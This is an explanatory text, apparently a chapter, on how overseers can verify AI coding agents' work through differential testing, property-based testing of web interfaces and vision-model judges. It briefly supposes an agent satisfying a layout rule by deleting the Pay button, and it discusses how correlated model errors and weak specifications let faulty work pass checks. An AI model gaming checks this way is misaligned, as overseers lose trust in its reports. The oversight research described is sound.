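| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 55 | 90 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

Two programs disagree less often when their errors are more correlated. An overseer who sees few disagreements might conclude that both programs are reliable, when they may be making the same mistakes. To tell the difference, someone has to check a sample of the outputs on which the programs agree, using another method.

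### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several versions of a program run at once and the system uses the majority's output. Some engineers also argued that two versions could simplify testing, because nobody would need to work out the correct output if the versions agreed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. A version failed a test if it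 crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

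Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused these mistakes, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

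The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and some former students objected that the student programmers had followed no strict development process, the program was small and 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. They said this was far lower than the available failure rates from the critics' own experiments. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed with a method close to the critics', had also found that failures weren't independent.

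Another objection, more important for differential testing, is that the experiment counted two versions as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed. A comparison would reveal that difference. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if most of its versions fail, no matter how. That is a good answer for a flight computer, which has to keep working, but an overseer may only need a warning. For that purpose, the 1,255 cases probably overstate how many failures a comparison would miss.

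Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had studied only one program and didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### The same experiment with coding agents

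In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment using the original specification. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On the million further inputs, 27 of these versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs in which each version failed at least once, φ was exactly 1 for 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems, meaning that both versions failed on the same inputs. The same was true of 81 of the 146 pairs written in different programming languages.

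The main shared mistake was in geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains all three. An agent could easily make a similar mistake when fitting a camera's view around a group of objects.

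Combining versions still helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. Much of that difference is due to one very bad version, without which single versions would have averaged about 173 failures. In nearly a third of the possible groups of three, at least two versions failed on the same input, so the vote failed too.

Comparing just two versions would also have been useful. If an overseer had compared one of the 21 faulty versions with another picked at random, there would have been a 27 in 47 chance, or about 57%, of picking one that never failed. That comparison would have exposed every failure in the faulty version. Newer models may do better, and none of the accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed.

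The shared specification may have caused some of the shared failures. According to Shape of Code, people often suggest this explanation, but no known published study tests it. bshastry (2026), who has compared implementations of the same protocol, argues similarly in *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess* that if two of them misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, their outputs will keep matching however many tests someone runs.

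### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The arithmetic above assumed that two wrong outputs always look alike. Studies of multiple-choice questions measure how often they actually do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

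*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the paper uses a measure that corrects for this. The measure is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is how much the models agree and c_exp is how much independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

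More recent results suggest that models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often did not select the correct answer.

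These percentages can replace the assumption that wrong outputs always match. With a correlation of 0.5 and an error rate of 10%, both programs are wrong on 5.5% of inputs. If their wrong outputs always match, an output they agree on has a 6% chance of being wrong. That chance falls to 5.3% if the wrong outputs match 87% of the time, and to 3.7% if they match 60% of the time. Wrong charts can differ in many more ways than wrong multiple-choice answers, so they may match less often. But if both programs plot the same wrong column, their charts could still match exactly.

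### When one reference program isn't enough

A single reference program can also make a testing method look better than it is. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, using programming contest tasks. For each task, they had several programs that a contest site had accepted and others it had rejected as faulty.

A language model wrote test inputs, and one accepted program supplied the expected outputs. The researchers then compared the model's original tests with those from an "evolutionary" method, which also altered the inputs and kept the most useful ones. The evolutionary tests seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points, depending on the model and set of tasks.

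They then ran the chosen inputs on the other accepted programs and removed every test on which any of them failed or disagreed with the reference. The gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points, so relying on a single reference had inflated the gain by about 9.5 to 14.9 points.

The main reason was that many altered inputs broke the rules of the task. For example, a program might receive an empty list when the task promises at least one item. Programs can do anything with such an input, so a difference between them doesn't show that one is faulty. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. From their judgements, the researchers estimated that 94.4% of all the disputed inputs were invalid and 3.6% were valid. The reviewers disagreed about the rest.

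Comparing against a second accepted program was enough to remove most of the inflation, reducing the apparent gain to between 3.6 and 4.3 points. But removing every test on which the accepted programs disagree also discards some good ones. Both reviewers judged 18 of the 300 inputs to be valid, and for 13 of those, the answers they worked out supported the original reference.

The study used two small models and text-based tasks, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the same problem could easily affect visual work. For example, a generated test might ask two plotting libraries to show negative values on a logarithmic axis, where they have no position. One library might leave the points out and the other might report an error, and neither would necessarily be wrong.

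### Asking again in other words

An overseer can also give the same agent the same task twice, in different words, and compare the results. This checks a metamorphic relation for the agent, with the two requests as inputs.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 office and shopping tasks, such as booking a flight, and reworded the requests using synonyms, a different order, irrelevant details or corrections partway through. It checked the final state of the booking system instead of the agent's wording or actions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on the more heavily reworded ones.

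Gupta had a program that could detect success. An overseer often has no such program but can still compare the two final results. For a chart, this means comparing the plotted numbers.

Repeating a request is a good way to catch occasional mistakes. If an agent confuses two columns in one run out of ten, a second run will usually give a different chart. But repetition won't reveal a misunderstanding that occurs every time, because both charts will be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing a model's prompts or the randomness of its output did not make its answers much more varied.

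To reduce shared mistakes, bshastry advises making the checks as independent as possible, for example by choosing a judge from a different model family. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that changing the agent or programming language only sometimes helps. Changing the method or the source material may help more. For example, one agent could compute the averages in a spreadsheet while another writes a script, or one could work from the client's email and the other from the experiment's protocol.

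Comparing interpretations before work begins could also help. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that used two independent specifications and checked them against each other before anyone wrote the software. An overseer could ask two agents to each list the column, units and statistic they intend to use, then compare the two short lists, which takes less time than comparing finished dashboards.

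### When both results are acceptable

If two agents each design a home page for a bakery, almost every pixel will differ. This shows only that the request allowed more than one design. The overseer should compare the parts that have one right answer, such as prices, opening hours and links.

A disagreement about facts or numbers still has several possible causes. The table gives some examples for two versions of the fertiliser chart.

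| Difference | Probable meaning |
| --- | --- |
| The bars have different heights | At least one agent made a mistake, or the request was unclear |
| One chart's error bars are 6 cm and the other's are 6.36 cm | One agent used the population standard deviation and the other used the sample version |
| The bars are in a different order | The request left the order open |
| The colours differ | The agents made different choices, which matters only if the client has a house style |

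The error bars need a decision from the client or a clearer caption, even if both calculations are correct. Ron and colleagues found a similar case in the missile specification, which didn't define exactly how to compare two angles. Two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The experiment counted these differences as failures because the reference program used one of the methods.

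Voting doesn't help with matters of taste. If two agents put the menu on the left and a third puts it at the top, the majority vote doesn't show that the left is better for the bakery's customers. The two agents may have learned the same habit from similar training data.

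## Property-based testing and its use on user interfaces

Property-based testing suits requirements that every acceptable page must satisfy. Two home pages for the same bakery can look completely different and both be acceptable, but a photograph shouldn't cover the prices on either one. To test this, the overseer needs only the rule and a way to generate many situations in which to check it, without a second program or a correct picture.

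### Properties, generators and runs

The method became popular through QuickCheck (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool for testing Haskell programs. The tester writes a *property*, a small function that returns true or false for a given input. A *generator* produces random inputs, and QuickCheck runs the property on 100 of them by default. If the property is false for any input, the tool stops and prints that input as a counterexample.

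Hughes's example showed that checking whether two reversals restore the original list is a weak test of a list-reversing program. Claessen and Hughes give a better rule: reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining the results in the opposite order. A program that returns its input unchanged fails this rule on the lists [2] and [−2, 1], because one side of the comparison is [2, −2, 1] and the other is [−2, 1, 2].

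A good property can still be a weak test if the generator picks poor inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The property applies only to lists that are already sorted, so QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 43 of them used an empty list. In a similar run, only 19 lists had more than one element. Short random lists are much more likely to be sorted, so QuickCheck had discarded most of the longer ones. They fixed this with a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

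QuickCheck can count how many inputs of each kind it used, and Claessen and Hughes warn that a programmer who ignores these counts may get a false sense of security from a large number of inadequate tests. The errors they found were divided about equally between the generators, the properties and the programs. If that ratio held for an agent's work, only about a third of failures would come from faults in the work itself. Claessen and Hughes still valued the mistaken properties, because each one revealed a misunderstanding of the program.

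### Shrinking a failure

A random counterexample can be so large that nobody can tell which part causes the failure. Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, added a step called *shrinking*, which tries smaller versions of a failing input and keeps any that still fail. GLFuzz does much the same when it undoes its changes to a shader.

Ideally, the tool would find the smallest failing input. *SmartCheck* (Pike, 2014) explains that this usually takes too much computation, because the tool would have to test every smaller input or prove that it passes. Practical tools instead look for an input small enough to understand.

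Pike compared several methods of shrinking counterexamples, using a property of five lists of numbers. The property failed when very negative numbers made a sum wrap round to a large positive one. Without shrinking, the average counterexample contained 83 numbers. QuickCheck's automatic method reduced this to 13, a carefully written custom method to 10, and Pike's own tool SmartCheck to 6. Two numbers are enough to break the property, so even SmartCheck usually left some unnecessary ones. One obvious way to write the shrinking step could produce over ten billion candidates and run for hours.

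Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos point out in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* that researchers routinely measure how well property-based testing tools find bugs, but rarely how well they shrink the failing inputs. Shrinking may matter just as much to an overseer who has to read the failures.

### What 1,000 passes are worth

A clean set of runs puts a limit on how often a property can fail. Suppose it fails on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces. The probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

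p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1,000 random cases all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Researchers also use this "rule of three" in medical trials, and *MCPA* (2019) applies it to properties of programs.

The bound falls slowly. To show that fewer than one case in 10,000 fails, the tester needs 30,000 clean runs, which would take over eight hours at one second per page. The count restarts after every repair, because the earlier runs tested a different program. The bound also covers only violations of the property, not faults that the property can't detect.

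Most importantly, the bound holds only for the generator's distribution of inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more. Only about 0.57% of inputs in the example are that large, so a default QuickCheck run of 100 cases would have a 56% chance of never entering the range where the fault might be. If the monitor later moved to a site where large inputs were common, the old bound would no longer apply.

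Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, deals with rare cases by combining proof and sampling. In the example, it proves that every input below 50 is safe and then samples only the inputs from 50 up. On programs whose failures cluster in small regions, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same certainty. DiSE handles only fairly simple programs with whole-number inputs, so it couldn't test a web page in its current form. But a tester can borrow the idea by running extra cases on narrow screens or long texts, then weighting the results by how common those cases are among real users.

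### Boxes, screen widths and contrast

A browser can report the position and size of every element on a page, which is enough to check many layout rules without examining the picture. An element stays inside its container if its left edge is no further left than the container's, its right edge no further right, and likewise for the top and bottom. Two elements a and b overlap if:

max(left_a, left_b) < min(right_a, right_b)

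and the same is true of their top and bottom edges. The property is that no element leaves its container and no two unrelated elements overlap, at any screen width. The generator can also vary the language, the text size and the amount of data.

The rule needs exceptions, because a drop-down menu is supposed to cover the page beneath it, and a carousel keeps some of its pictures off screen until the viewer swipes. Without these exceptions, the check will constantly raise false alarms, but if the overseer makes them too broad, it will miss real collisions.

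ReDeCheck, a research tool by Thomas Walsh, Gregory Kapfhammer and Phil McMinn, checks responsive web pages, which rearrange themselves to fit the screen, without needing rules written for each page. It records how elements sit relative to one another at many widths, then looks for inconsistencies, such as two elements that are side by side on most screens but collide on slightly narrower ones. It also flags elements that stick out of their container or the screen, items that wrap onto a new line on their own, and layouts that appear only within a small range of widths. In a 2017 study of 26 live web pages, it found 33 distinct failures on 16 of them.

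That is a high rate for pages already in public use, so developers probably rarely check screen widths between those of common devices. But a tool that reads positions from the browser can also report collisions that nobody can see, such as two transparent margins touching.

Contrast has a simple numerical rule. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, define the contrast ratio between two colours as:

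(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The ratio is therefore 21 for black on white and 1 for two identical colours. Normal text needs a ratio of at least 4.5, and large text at least 3.

This rule catches the pale grey text that a comparison of accessibility trees would miss. Its threshold is a convention, though. On a white background, grey level 118 out of 255 has a contrast ratio of 4.54 and passes, while level 119 has a ratio of 4.48 and fails, although no one could tell them apart. Text over a photograph has no single background colour, so the tester must decide which pixels to compare. The standard exempts logos and disabled buttons.

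### A Pay button that leaves the screen

Suppose an agent builds a shop's checkout page. The bottom row has a label for the total, with a Pay button to its right, and the row can't wrap onto a second line. The agent has looked at the page only in English, where the label is "Total including VAT" and everything fits.

The property is that the Pay button's right edge never passes the edge of the screen. The generator picks a width from 320 to 1,920 pixels, one of five languages, a light or dark theme and a basket of 1 to 20 items.

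For simplicity, let every character be 8 pixels wide. The row has a left margin of 16 pixels and a gap of 8 pixels before the button, and the button is 32 pixels wider than its text. In English, the button's right edge is at 16 + 152 + 8 + 56 = 232 pixels. The German label, "Gesamtbetrag einschließlich Mehrwertsteuer", has 42 characters, and the German button reads "Zahlen", so the right edge is at 16 + 336 + 8 + 80 = 440 pixels. The button starts at 360 pixels, so on a 320-pixel screen the customer can't see any of it.

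The generator finds a failure on a 412-pixel screen, and the tool shrinks it:

| Change | Width | Language | Theme | Items | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original failure) | 412 | German | dark | 14 | fails |
| Fewer items | 412 | German | dark | 1 | still fails, so keep the change |
| Light theme | 412 | German | light | 1 | still fails, so keep the change |
| English | 412 | English | light | 1 | passes, so go back to German |
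| Narrowest screen | 320 | German | light | 1 | still fails, so keep the change |

The overseer can now send the agent a short report saying that the Pay button is missing in German on a 320-pixel screen with one item in the basket. Neither of them has to check whether the dark theme or the 14 items contributed.

The shrunken case could also mislead the agent into thinking the fault affects only very small phones, when it affects every screen narrower than 440 pixels. SmartCheck would help here because, after shrinking a counterexample, it replaces parts of it with random values and reports which parts can vary while the test still fails.

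The example also shows how much the choice of distribution matters. The page fails at 120 of the 1,601 possible widths, and only in one of five languages, so 1.5% of the generated cases fail. A run of 100 cases would miss the fault about 22% of the time. If the shop is in Germany and 60% of its customers use phones narrower than 440 pixels, 60% will have trouble paying. Yet a tester who knew only that fewer than 2% of the generated cases failed might think the page was good enough to release.

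### Rules about behaviour over time

Many interface faults appear only after a series of clicks. O'Connor and Wickström (2022) describe Quickstrom, a tool that tests web apps against rules about how they should behave over time. The tester lists the possible actions, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. Quickstrom then performs hundreds of them at random and checks the rules as it goes.

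The rules use *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example, this rule keeps people who haven't logged in away from a finances page:

□ (LoggedIn ∨ page ≠ "Finances")

One bad state breaks an "always" rule. An "eventually" rule is harder to test, because a menu that is still disabled when the test stops might have been enabled one click later. Quickstrom therefore lets the tester attach numbers to the operators. The rule □₁₀₀ ◇₅ menuEnabled makes the tool check at least 100 states, and look at five or more states before concluding that the menu will stay disabled. The verdict is still a presumption, since no test can run forever.

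O'Connor and Wickström tried this on TodoMVC, a to-do list app that developers have built in dozens of web frameworks from the same English description. They turned the description into about 300 lines of rules and tested 43 versions, of which 20 failed. Versions still under review failed about as often as mature ones (8 of 17 compared with 12 of 26). The three plain JavaScript versions that served as reference examples all failed.

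Some of the faults were obvious, such as missing checkboxes, but others appeared only after an unusual series of actions. In one version, if a user created an item, double-clicked to edit it, erased its text and pressed Enter, the item seemed to be gone. It came back when the user clicked the button that marks every item as complete. Someone trying the app for a few minutes would probably never do this.

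The researchers tested each version ten times to see how often a run missed a fault that other runs had found. With the numbers on the operators set to 50, the tests could expose every fault but often missed the complicated ones. At 100, they caught most faults reliably, and a version that passed took about 42 seconds to test. Longer runs caught slightly more.

Some of the 20 failures are not clear faults, because the English description left gaps that the researchers had to fill. It doesn't specify what should happen to half-typed text when the user changes which items are visible, and they assumed that the text should stay. Four versions lost such text, either then or when the user deleted the last item, making this the most common fault. They called another case "dubious" because the description didn't forbid it. An overseer who turns a client's request into rules will have to make similar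 decisions, and will need to ask the client whether some failures are faults.

Wickström has since started Bombadil, a successor to Quickstrom, at the software-testing company Antithesis. In *There and Back Again* (Wickström, 2026), he writes that Quickstrom's special-purpose languages had been a huge obstacle to adoption, so Bombadil's rules use TypeScript, which many web developers already know. One example rule requires every error message to disappear within five seconds. Antithesis' *The BugBash podcast* gives simpler rules, such as that a loading spinner must eventually disappear and that the screen must never go blank. These apply to almost any app, so an overseer could use them on an agent's work without first studying what the app is for. In April 2026, Wickström began extending Bombadil to text-only programs that run in a terminal (*The Bombadil Terminal Experiment*).

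### What existing component tests leave unchecked

Most web apps contain ready-made components such as menus, date pickers and buttons. The components' developers test them, but a test can use a feature without checking that it works. *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 214 components from four popular libraries.

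The researchers had language models read each component's code and documentation and list the metamorphic relations it should satisfy. For example, changing a menu's placement setting should move the menu to the matching position. People checked 420 of these relations and judged 88.6% usable. The researchers then worked out which relations the existing tests exercised, and whether the tests also checked the outcome.

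The tests exercised more than 80% of the relations but checked only 42.5% to 47.6%, depending on the language model. A test for the dropdown menu triggered its automatic change of position but didn't check where the menu ended up. Ordinary coverage figures, which measure how much of the code the tests run, didn't reveal the gap. Of the 146 components whose tests ran at least 90% of the code's statements, only 61 had tests that checked half or more of the relations.

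Layout components had the weakest tests. Among the types of relation, the tests were least likely to check how a component handles content that is too long for its space. They checked only 17.4% of these relations and didn't exercise 45% of them at all. A fault of this kind, in handling long content, pushed the Pay button off the screen. An agent that builds a page from well-known components can't assume that their developers have tested them with long German labels.

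The researchers also seeded 200 faults, each of which broke one relation, and ran the existing tests.

| What the existing tests did with the relation | Seeded faults | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exercised it and checked the outcome | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Exercised it without checking the outcome | 80 | 38 (47.5%) |
| Did not exercise it | 40 | 0 |

The difference between 60% and 47.5% could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. More worryingly, the tests missed 40% of the faults even where the researchers had classed the relation as checked. A test may check one example of a relation while the fault affects another, so it helps to generate many examples.

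Pei and colleagues also added a check to 200 of the tests that lacked one. In 84 cases, the component didn't behave as the relation predicted. They don't count these as confirmed faults, because the language model may have inferred the wrong relation or the check may have expressed it incorrectly.

### Agents that write properties

Thinking of good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which is one reason property-based testing is less common than testing single examples. Agents can now do some of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic, had an agent search for bugs in 100 Python packages, including the plotting library Matplotlib.

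The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties and wrote tests for them using Hypothesis, a property-based testing library. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the test or the code was wrong, then revised the test or wrote a bug report. It produced 984 reports from 933 modules.

The researchers couldn't review all the reports, so they had Claude score them, took a random sample of 50 from the top 80%, and judged each by hand. They then developed a stricter scoring scheme and reviewed all 21 reports that got full marks.

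| Reports reviewed | Number | Valid bugs | Valid and worth reporting | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample from the top 80% | 50 | 28 | 16 | 22 |
| Full marks under the stricter scheme | 21 | 18 | 17 | 3 |

The false-alarm rate in the sample was 44% (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). The rate for all 984 reports is probably somewhat higher, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. The judgements are also uncertain, since the two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases. The models of late 2026 are well ahead of Opus 4.1 and may raise fewer false alarms.

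Scoring made the reports far more manageable, since 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports were valid. But if even half of the other reports were valid, an overseer who read only those 21 would miss several hundred bugs. Computing cost about $10 per valid bug, not counting the time people spent separating bugs from false alarms.

Some of the bugs were serious enough for maintainers to act on. In NumPy, which most scientific Python programs use, a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix. The agent also reported that a date library's Easter function sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The library's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars, but agreed that it was confusing. The agent had no way to tell a bug from a strange but deliberate choice.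 Interfaces are full of such choices, so this problem would probably be worse when testing them.

### Rules that a blank page satisfies

A blank page would pass every layout rule described so far, because it has no overlapping boxes, no text with poor contrast and nothing outside the screen. The Pay button's rule has the same weakness, because an agent could satisfy it by removing the button. The tester should add a rule that the page always shows exactly one Pay button.

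A rule like this is easy to leave out. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how developers tell AI models what they want, describes a property-based test for a sorting function that checks that each number in the output is no larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The tester also needs to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

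Even experts write rules that are too weak. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing*, a May 2026 post by Feng and Sergey on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, examines specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. If a specification allows wrong answers, proving that a program meets it doesn't show that the program is correct. Feng and Sergey looked for such gaps with property-based tests, which take much less effort than proofs. They found that about 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak, even though people had written and published them.

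AI models make the same kind of mistake. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined Lean specifications written by Claude and found that missing constraints were more common than constraints with the wrong meaning. A missing constraint is harder for a reviewer to notice because every line in the specification may be correct.

Adding rules can exclude a blank page, but it can't ensure that a page looks good. A page with every box in place and every letter readable may still have five clashing fonts and three competing headlines, so a person or a vision judge has to assess its appearance.

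### Screens that the generator never reaches

Suppose the shop shows a receipt after a successful payment, and the receipt page has an error message that never disappears. A tool that types random digits into the card field will almost never enter a valid number, so it won't reach that page. The rule that every error message disappears within five seconds will pass thousands of times without being checked there. According to wal.sh's *Bombadil for SPAs*, a set of such tests is only as good as its rules, the data it extracts from the page and the states it reaches.

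The overseer can give the tool a test card number, or start some runs from a saved session on the receipt page. It also helps to have the tool count how many runs reached each screen, as QuickCheck counted its empty lists, because a screen with a count of zero is untested even if every run passed.

Counting how much code the tests ran is less reliable. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026) describes property-based tests that a language model wrote for compilers of AI programs. The tests' coverage figures were misleading because they mostly reflected error-handling code. The equivalent for the checkout page would be a thousand runs that all end at "invalid card number".

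Kim also describes tests of an authorisation system in which a new generator found 28% more problems before release than a hand-coded one. The tests relied on about 80 handwritten property checks, so people still had to think of good rules.

### Rules copied from the code

As with metamorphic relations, properties are less trustworthy when the agent that wrote the code also writes them. If the agent misunderstands how a discount affects tax, it may write a property that computes the total in the same wrong way, and the test will pass on every basket.

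The risk remains when the agent tests someone else's code. Maaz and colleagues instructed their agent to test only properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but if a comment is wrong in the same way as the code, the property will be wrong too.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied this problem. The researchers gave language models a plain-English requirement and code that might or might not meet it, and had the models write a formal specification. Incorrect code could still pass verification, either because the specification was too weak or because the code had misled the model. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve the problem.

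A generator can also copy the code's assumptions. The checkout page's stylesheet might declare a minimum width of 440 pixels. An agent that read the stylesheet could reasonably generate only widths of 440 pixels or more, and the Pay button would pass every test. If the agent saw only the client's request, which mentions customers on phones, it would have no reason to leave out narrow screens.

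## Judgement by people and by vision models

A checkout page can keep its Pay button visible at every width and in every language and still leave customers unsure whether they have paid. No layout rule would catch that. After applying the rules, an overseer usually still has to judge whether the page is clear, whether the figure is honest, and whether the work is what the client asked for.

Judging visual work requires looking at it, and sometimes requires other information too. To tell whether a chart is honest, a judge needs to know its data and what viewers will use it for. To tell whether a picture matches a request, the judge needs to read the request. An overseer who uses a vision model as the judge therefore has to give it this information along with the screenshot.

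### Three ways to set up a vision judge

The simplest judge is a model that scores screenshots. A tool opens the page in a browser and takes the screenshots. The overseer gives them to the judge with the client's request and asks for a score from 0 to 10 with reasons. The page passes if the score reaches a chosen threshold. This takes one model call, but the score combines everything the judge noticed, so a 7 is hard to interpret.

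A written checklist makes the score more specific. For the checkout page, one item might be "the total includes delivery" and another "the error message explains how to correct the card number". *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge from the Qwen Team that uses such a checklist. The judge receives the request, the source code, any browser error messages and several screenshots, including one with the menus and tabs open. It gives each item a score from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, a partly finished feature gets 4 to 7, and one that exists but doesn't work gets 2 to 5. If two scores seem to fit, the judge should give the lower one.

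Screenshots and code still don't show what happens when somebody presses Pay, so the Qwen Team also built a judge that uses a recording of the page in operation. It works in four steps:

1. A program collects information about the page, such as its accessibility tree and the keys it responds to, and a model writes the criteria for judging it.
2. A planning model lists all the clicks, scrolls and key presses needed to try out the page.
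3. A browser carries out the list and records the screen, the changes to the page's elements and any error messages.
4. The judge scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the criteria.

The team had the planner write the whole list of actions in advance because an agent that chooses each action after seeing the last result needs more computing power, and its early mistakes affect later steps. But a fixed list can't adapt, so if a cookie notice blocks the first click, the rest of the recording may show very little.

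| Set-up | What the judge receives | Example of a fault it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot score | Pictures and the request | The Pay button does nothing |
| Checklist | Pictures, code, the request and a list of items | The page charges twice after a double click, which nobody put on the list |
| Operation | A recording of the page in use, the code and criteria | The page behind a button that the planner never pressed is broken |

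### How well a checklist judge agreed with people

The Qwen Team tested its checklist judge on 671 web-development tasks, using pages from eight models. The checklists had 25.9 items on average. About 38% of the items concerned function, 19% content, and 26% visual design and layout combined. The team compared the judge's results with human ratings, both for ranking the eight models and for comparing individual pages.

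| Judge | Instructions | Spearman correlation of rankings | Kendall correlation of rankings | Agreement on individual comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 41.4% |

Both correlations are 1 when two rankings are identical. Spearman's is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's is τ = (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings order alike and b is the number they order differently. Eight models form 28 pairs, so a judge with a Kendall correlation of 0.786 ordered 25 pairs as people did, and one with 0.714 ordered 24. A difference of one pair is too small to call either judge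 better at ranking.

Agreement on individual comparisons looks very low, probably because of ties. If every comparison had to have a winner, random guessing would agree with people half the time, and a judge that did worse than that on single pages could hardly have ranked the models so well. The Qwen Team doesn't define the measure or explain how it counted ties. If "about equal" was a third possible verdict, random guessing would score 33%, and a tie called by only one side would count as a disagreement.

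Two details fit this explanation. First, the strict instructions spread the scores out more, which should produce fewer ties, and agreement rose slightly with both judges. Second, eight models and 671 tasks allow 18,788 comparisons, but the team used 15,698. It may have dropped some of the others because people saw no difference, though missing pages could also explain the gap.

So these figures don't show whether the judge was wrong about 60% of pages or right about most of them. It would help to know how often two people agreed on the same comparisons, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

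### Why a good ranking can make a poor gate

Even without the problem of ties, a judge can be excellent at ranking systems and poor at deciding whether to accept one page. Suppose it prefers the better of two systems on 55% of tasks, and its errors are independent. Over n tasks, the expected lead over an even split, measured in standard deviations, is:

z = (p − 0.5)√n / √(p(1 − p))

If the judge is right on 55% of tasks (p = 0.55), then over 671 tasks (n = 671, z = 2.6) it would put the better system first about 99.5% of the time. Its verdict on any single task would still be wrong 45% of the time, and an overseer with one dashboard to approve has no other tasks to average over. Asking the judge again can reduce random errors but can't correct something it misreads every time.

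Unlike a ranking, a gate also needs a pass mark. The Qwen Team's strict instructions lowered the scores without changing the order of the models. With a pass mark of 7, switching to those instructions could make the gate reject many unchanged pages that had previously passed.

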